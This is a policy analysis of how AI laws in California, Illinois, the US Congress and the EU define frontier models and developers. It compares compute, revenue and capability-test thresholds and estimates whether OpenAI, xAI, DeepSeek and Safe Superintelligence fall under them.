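Capability tests have a practical advantage over compute counts because outsiders can repeat them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that checking a developer's training compute may require monitoring its chips. They cite an earlier New York law on AI to show why outside checks matter. When regulated companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't.

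Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that need closer scrutiny. But the filter's threshold has to be low enough. If a law required capability tests only above 10^25 FLOP, nobody would have to test the distilled model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The 2026 executive order

The U.S. government adopted a capability test in June 2026, though only for a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, refers to "covered frontier models" but contains no compute threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable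 a model must be to count as covered, after consulting other officials.

Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

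Classifying the tests makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, and avoids revealing which hacking skills most concern the government. But it also means a company can't work out its own status from public information, and outsiders can't check the director's decision. That is acceptable in a voluntary scheme but would be hard to defend in a law with penalties of $1 million a day, because constitutional due process entitles companies to fair notice of what a law requires.

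The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. It is unconfirmed whether the director has set the threshold, and the public may never see it.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute. Maldonado reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That would be growth of almost 90% a year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) repeats the figures and says only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in July 2026.

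Maldonado argues that a category meant for a handful of systems will soon contain a couple of hundred. But the number of companies would grow more slowly, because one developer usually makes several models. If 20 companies made 200 models, each would publish about ten transparency reports over several years but would need at most one safety framework. The projection is therefore a stronger argument for simplifying the reports on individual models than for exempting developers.

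The threshold also misses increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated means that efficiency increases about 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to yearly increases of 1.8 to 5.3 times. They based the estimate on how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so it does not include later gains from training models to reason.

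The next table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A threefold gain each year is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and a sixfold gain is slightly above their range. The costs assume the earlier price of about $139 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| | Efficiency gain of 3 times a year | Efficiency gain of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed today | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
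| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cost after two years, at today's price | About $15 million | About $4 million |

After two years at the slower rate, the model would be far below the American threshold but just above the European one. At the faster rate, it would be below both.

A legislature would have to divide the threshold by nine or 36 within two years to keep covering models with today's capability, but raise it to keep covering only the few largest models. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same period.

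The right direction to move the threshold depends on the law's purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when the 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. A model above the threshold would have had abilities that nobody could predict. If the purpose is to watch unfamiliar models, regulators can raise the threshold as they come to understand each generation. The paper compares this approach with American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until it appears on an official list.

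Raising the threshold makes less sense if the purpose is to prevent particular harms. A model that regulators know well is just as useful to someone building a weapon. The American texts define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by whether a model is new. That definition favors continuing to cover a dangerous level of capability as it becomes cheaper to reach. But a lower threshold would eventually cover too many developers for regulators to supervise closely.

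### Who may change the threshold

The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. The Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period. In published answers to questions about the AI Act, the Commission says it might adjust the figure or introduce additional thresholds.

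The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with the bill's own standard for setting them. Suppose a review in 2029 found that models trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP posed catastrophic risk. The standard would call for a threshold low enough to include those models, but the Under Secretary could not lower it from 10^26. The published review would only have to explain whether an increase was justified, so it might not mention the problem.

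An increase might also be hard to undo. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 and later regretted it, repealing the regulation would restore the original 10^26. Companies newly covered as a result could argue that the repeal lowered the threshold, which the bill does not authorize the official to do.

The 180-day wait before an increase takes effect also serves little purpose. Waiting periods usually give newly regulated companies time to prepare, but an increase covers no new companies. The wait would mainly keep companies under duties that the official had already found unnecessary. It would be more useful if the bill also allowed decreases.

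California's Department of Technology has no power to change SB 53's definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it must send the legislature recommendations on whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the California Department of Technology, it must take five considerations into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow;
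- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply;
- how simple it is to decide who and what the law covers;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The instruction to align with federal law could extend the FRONTIER Act's one-way rule to California. If Congress passed the bill without overriding state law, and the Under Secretary then raised the federal threshold to 10^27, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it found this inconsistent with SB 53's purposes.

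The last three considerations closely match those that Bommasani and colleagues recommended a few months before SB 53 became law. Compute is better suited to giving early and simple answers, while capability tests are better suited to outside verification, at least for models the public can use. The department could recommend combining the two, but it would have to explain why the benefit justified a more complicated definition.

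The department accepted public input until June 1, 2026, and reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name. Whether it has published the responses or its first report is unconfirmed. If the legislature adopted a recommendation through an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would not take effect until January 1, 2028. By then, if compute efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match a model from the start of 2027 with a third of the compute.

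| Text | Who can act | Can that person or body lower the compute threshold? | Can they add a capability test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Yes, through benchmarks and indicators |
| SB 53 (California) | Department of Technology | Only by recommending it to the legislature | Only by recommending it to the legislature |
| SB 1047 (California), final version, vetoed | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Yes | No |
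| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency | No compute threshold | Already uses one, for cyber capabilities |

Being able to raise or lower a threshold may not be enough. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A compute threshold for AI could also become obsolete if developers came to rely mostly on inference, and changing the number would not fix that.

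### Legal limits on delegating the definition

Congress can let an agency define a frontier model, but it has to do so clearly. Until 2024, if a statute was ambiguous, federal courts generally accepted a reasonable interpretation by the agency responsible for it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency's view only if they find it persuasive.

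*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the statutory term "small electric motor" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to be small. A federal court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. A court today would choose the better interpretation itself, unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

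A statute that covered "the most advanced models" without assigning anyone to define them would invite the same dispute. If an agency set a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a court might not uphold it. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by expressly letting the Under Secretary increase specified numbers. But an express power to increase a number doesn't authorize an agency to lower it or add a capability test.

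Giving the agency more freedom creates a different legal risk. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. Statutes usually pass this test, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the majority kept the existing one. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and exclude the rest, would very likely pass.

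The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle to replacing one kind of threshold with another. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that needs little training compute. Companies could argue that Congress never clearly authorized such a large expansion, and a court skeptical of regulation might agree.

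Changing a threshold through ordinary rulemaking can also take from several months to several years. A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. White House review of important rules often adds several more months. If a change took 18 months, efficiency would improve about fivefold over that period if it tripled every year, and almost 15-fold if it grew sixfold every year, so a figure based on the evidence at the start would be out of date by the end. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and Congress can set a deadline or shorten the procedure by statute.

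Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, to develop a capability-based definition and a process for updating it. To survive a legal challenge, the statute should expressly authorize capability tests, identify the dangers they must measure, and let the Center replace tests that stop working. It would also have to make the definition binding, since the Center mainly develops voluntary standards and does not regulate companies.

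## Checking the definitions against real developers

Most developers do not publish how much compute they used to train a model, and the American laws do not require them to. A transparency report under California's SB 53 must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act, contains no requirement to state training compute. Outsiders therefore have to estimate whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

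Estimates of how many models or companies the California law covers differ widely. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The United States Studies Centre counted three, but it also said California's attorney general could adjust the definitions, a power the final Act does not grant. Brookings put the threshold several orders of magnitude above any current model, yet counted five to eight companies under the law.

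Brookings must be wrong about the threshold, because Llama 3.1 405B was already within a factor of three of it in 2024. The two claims also conflict, because a company that hasn't trained or started to train a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

### A newer OpenAI model with less compute

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is probably above 10^26 FLOP, although OpenAI has not disclosed a figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which gives 2 × 10^26. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing a run across several computing clusters, "aiming for another 10x jump". That was a goal, so the actual multiple may have been lower, but it would have to be five or less for GPT-4.5 to fall outside the definition.

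GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was stronger at many tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably took less compute in total to train than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers all later stages. New reasoning techniques then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experiments than competition with other laboratories allowed.

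Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer would match that model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. At the earlier price of $139 million for 10^26 FLOP, the $22 million total buys about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a rough floor for GPT-5's training compute, since OpenAI scaled up its post-training.

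The upper limit on GPT-5's training compute is whatever GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. A budget of that size would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. GPT-5 could therefore be on either side of the American threshold, but it is probably above the European one.

OpenAI is a frontier developer under California law regardless, because it trained GPT-4.5. The uncertainty about GPT-5's total affects duties that apply to each model. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5 today and its total was 9 × 10^25 operations, OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report on it. The total might also depend on the counting rule, since a larger model may have written some of the training data.

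The federal FRONTIER Act's spending test is easier to apply. Using press reports of projected spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The total of about $14 billion exceeds the $10 billion over 36 months that the top tier requires, even without counting salaries. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the model's training compute is unconfirmed.

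### Grok 3 and Musk's other companies

Grok 3, which xAI released ten days before GPT-4.5, is the first model above 10^26 in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its compute figure is also an estimate. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI had not disclosed the model's architecture or parameter count. It had disclosed that pretraining took at least ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, and that xAI's computing system contained 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

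The second 100,000 chips arrived too late to be used for the whole run, so a cautious estimate counts only the first 100,000. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips achieved are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 60 days | 80 days | 120 days |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 45% |
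| Total with 100,000 chips | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| Total with 40,000 chips | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

Grok 3 is above the threshold across the whole range. At 30% of peak speed, the run would have stayed below it only if it had lasted less than 39 days. The comparison with Grok 2 gives a similar result. Some outsiders estimate that Grok 2 used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and ten times that is 3 × 10^26.

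With 40,000 chips and the same assumptions, the range would include the threshold. The high figure in each row is three times the low one, so the estimate can't show whether a model crossed the threshold if the middle of its range is between about 6 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26. In those cases, a regulator would need the developer's own records.

Grok 4 is further above the threshold, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a run on trend in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have made such runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them.

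The revenue test is harder to apply to xAI because it has been through two acquisitions. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. X and SpaceX each have billions of dollars in annual revenue, so xAI belongs in California's large tier. It may have belonged there even without the deals, because California counts the revenue of companies under common control, and Musk controlled all three.

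SpaceX has since gained another source of revenue unrelated to its own models. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, which would exceed California's annual revenue threshold in about 12 days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, X's sales alone would meet the large tier's revenue test. The top tier is less certain because its spending test counts AI development costs but not the cost of chips that SpaceX rents to others, and public figures don't separate the two.

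### A Chinese developer far below the threshold

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights and unusually full training figures. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 3% of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

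DeepSeek's other disclosures support this total. The company reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. To reach the total in that time, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is about a third of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision, a normal rate for a large run.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for V3 excluded the cost of R1, the reasoning model that served as V3's teacher. Epoch AI's model count treats V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Even if a regulator counted V3's original pretraining twice, the total would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below both thresholds.

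Kimi K2, a 2025 model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, used an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Neither figure shows whether the thresholds cover the larger models that Chinese developers have released since.

DeepSeek's location does not exempt it. JD Supra notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to people in those states. If DeepSeek trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and offered it in those states, it would probably have to file the same reports as an American company. A state might still struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

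### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At the price given earlier, that money would pay for more than 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It is unconfirmed whether the company has done any.

If it has, it is a frontier developer in California, but only in the light tier. Developers in that tier do not have to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so a company that only uses its models internally would be exempt from the reports most relevant to it. It also would not have to publish transparency reports until it releases a model.

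This fits poorly with SB 53's stated aims. The Act's instructions for the yearly review of definitions describe the large tier as one for "well-resourced" developers. Its findings express concern about burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a laboratory with $3 billion may be neither small nor behind the frontier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could meet the large tier's spending test and still fail the revenue test, unless interest counts as revenue. At 4%, $3 billion earns $10 million a month, so the accumulated interest would pass the $50 million test in the sixth month.

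### How the definitions apply

The table uses the compute estimates above. For the European Union, a "frontier model" means one that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, and a "frontier developer" means the provider of such a model.

| Developer and question | California | Illinois, from 2027 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier model? | GPT-4.5 probably; GPT-5 unclear | GPT-4.5 probably; GPT-5 unclear | GPT-4.5 probably; GPT-5 unclear | Both, probably |
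| OpenAI: frontier developer? | Probably | Unclear from GPT-4.5 alone | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI: large developer? | Yes, if a frontier developer | Yes, if a frontier developer | Very large, if a frontier developer | No revenue tier |
| xAI: frontier model? | Grok 3 and Grok 4, very probably | Grok 3 and Grok 4, very probably | Grok 3 and Grok 4, very probably | Both |
| xAI: frontier developer? | Very probably | Unclear from these models alone | Very probably | Yes |
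| xAI: large developer? | Yes, if a frontier developer | Yes, if a frontier developer | Large, probably; very large unclear | No revenue tier |
| DeepSeek: frontier model? | V3 and R1, no | V3 and R1, no | V3 and R1, no | Not presumed |
| DeepSeek: frontier developer? | Not from these models | Not from these models | Not from these models | Not from these models |
| DeepSeek: large developer? | Not from these models | Not from these models | Not from these models | No revenue tier |
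| Safe Superintelligence: frontier model? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence: frontier developer? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence: large developer? | No, without sales | No, without sales | Unclear | No revenue tier |

It is unclear whether the Illinois Act covers OpenAI and xAI because the Act uses the word "trains" and both companies finished these models before 2027. Either company would clearly fall under the Act if it trained another model above the threshold after the law takes effect.

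### Which companies act as if the law covers them

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, although estimates of its compute would not have shown that the law required one. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. That is less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic may have trained or started training a larger model since then, or may have preferred publishing a framework to arguing about how much compute it had used.

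OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish safety frameworks, but most of them had one before the law existed. The legislature's findings describe such frameworks as an established voluntary practice. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that a company has crossed the threshold or accepts that it has. It is unconfirmed which of the four have adopted a framework specifically to comply with SB 53, or whether any company has disputed that the law covers it or declined to publish a framework.

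Illinois should soon provide better evidence. The Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency management agency to publish a list, starting in January 2027, of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will identify companies that accept that they are large frontier developers. A missing company could be below a threshold or have failed to file.

Counts of models can't fill this gap. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection leaves out unannounced models, although SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training. The projection also counts versions built on the same pretraining run as one model, while the Act can require a new report for each substantially modified version. Epoch AI had compute figures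 for only 44 of the 70 notable models released in 2023.

### Checking a claim from outside

A developer's claim to be below the threshold is easiest to check when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can count the parameters, and the published design shows how many the model uses on each token. The number of training tokens is harder to verify, but an outsider can calculate how many a breach would have required and judge whether that is plausible. To reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 450 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as it reported. This calculation does not cover reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute without any new text.

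When a model's weights are secret, an outsider can start by estimating how much computing capacity its developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. The estimate shows that OpenAI could easily cross the threshold, but not that any particular model did. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and Epoch AI found that most of its 2024 compute went to experiments.

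Chip counts are more useful for a small laboratory. With 3,000 H100s at the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than two and a half years, so the laboratory's claim to be below the threshold would be credible. The outsider has to count all the chips the laboratory uses, including those it rents, because ownership can differ widely from use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, and SpaceX owns chips that other developers use.

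Electricity use can help estimate the number of chips, because OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its chips. The length of a training run is harder to observe. A release date gives only the latest date training could have ended, and a developer may use the same building for several runs at once.

If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. To find large Chinese models, it searched two Chinese leaderboards for models that scored above others known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. Benchmark scores are useful for finding candidates, but they are poor evidence in a dispute about a threshold. The inference holds only if models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, so it would overestimate the total for an efficient model like GPT-5 or a distilled one.

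Cost can also be used to check whether a model is above the threshold. At $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million implies 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is more than a quarter lower than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5 × 10^26, but both are above the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger duties. A developer that buys services from another company may not know how much compute those services used, but an auditor can see their cost on the invoice.

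The strongest evidence is in the developer's own logs, which record the chips, hours and processing speed of each run. From 2028, Illinois will give outside auditors access to the materials they reasonably need. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company can refuse by claiming it is below the compute threshold. Nobody outside the company will then see the records that could disprove that claim unless the attorney general investigates.

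### Wrong measure, wrong person and wrong period

The most serious errors in these cases come from measuring the wrong thing. GPT-5 may have needed less than 10^26 FLOP to outperform a model that used more. The threshold can also overstate a large model's importance. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The revenue test has a similar problem with Safe Superintelligence, because sales do not measure how much a laboratory can spend on training.

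Errors from counting the wrong company's revenue affect xAI most. Revenue from satellite subscriptions and rent paid by a rival laboratory can count toward its tier, although neither makes Grok more dangerous. In practice this does little harm, because xAI has trained some of the largest known models and can afford a framework. The same rule would be harder to defend for a small laboratory whose controlling shareholder also owned a supermarket chain.

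GPT-4.5 shows how a law can classify a developer using the wrong period. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for software developers in July 2025, before any of the state laws took effect. In California, that one training run can make OpenAI a frontier developer permanently, while in Illinois it may not count at all. A test based on last year's revenue can instead miss current activity, and could leave Safe Superintelligence in the light tier for most of the first year in which it sells a powerful model.

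Errors about which person or period a definition covers currently make little difference for OpenAI and xAI, because both companies are still training models and have revenue far above the state threshold. An error in what the definition measures can still remove duties for a particular model. If OpenAI's strongest model next year used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI's California framework would not have to cover it.
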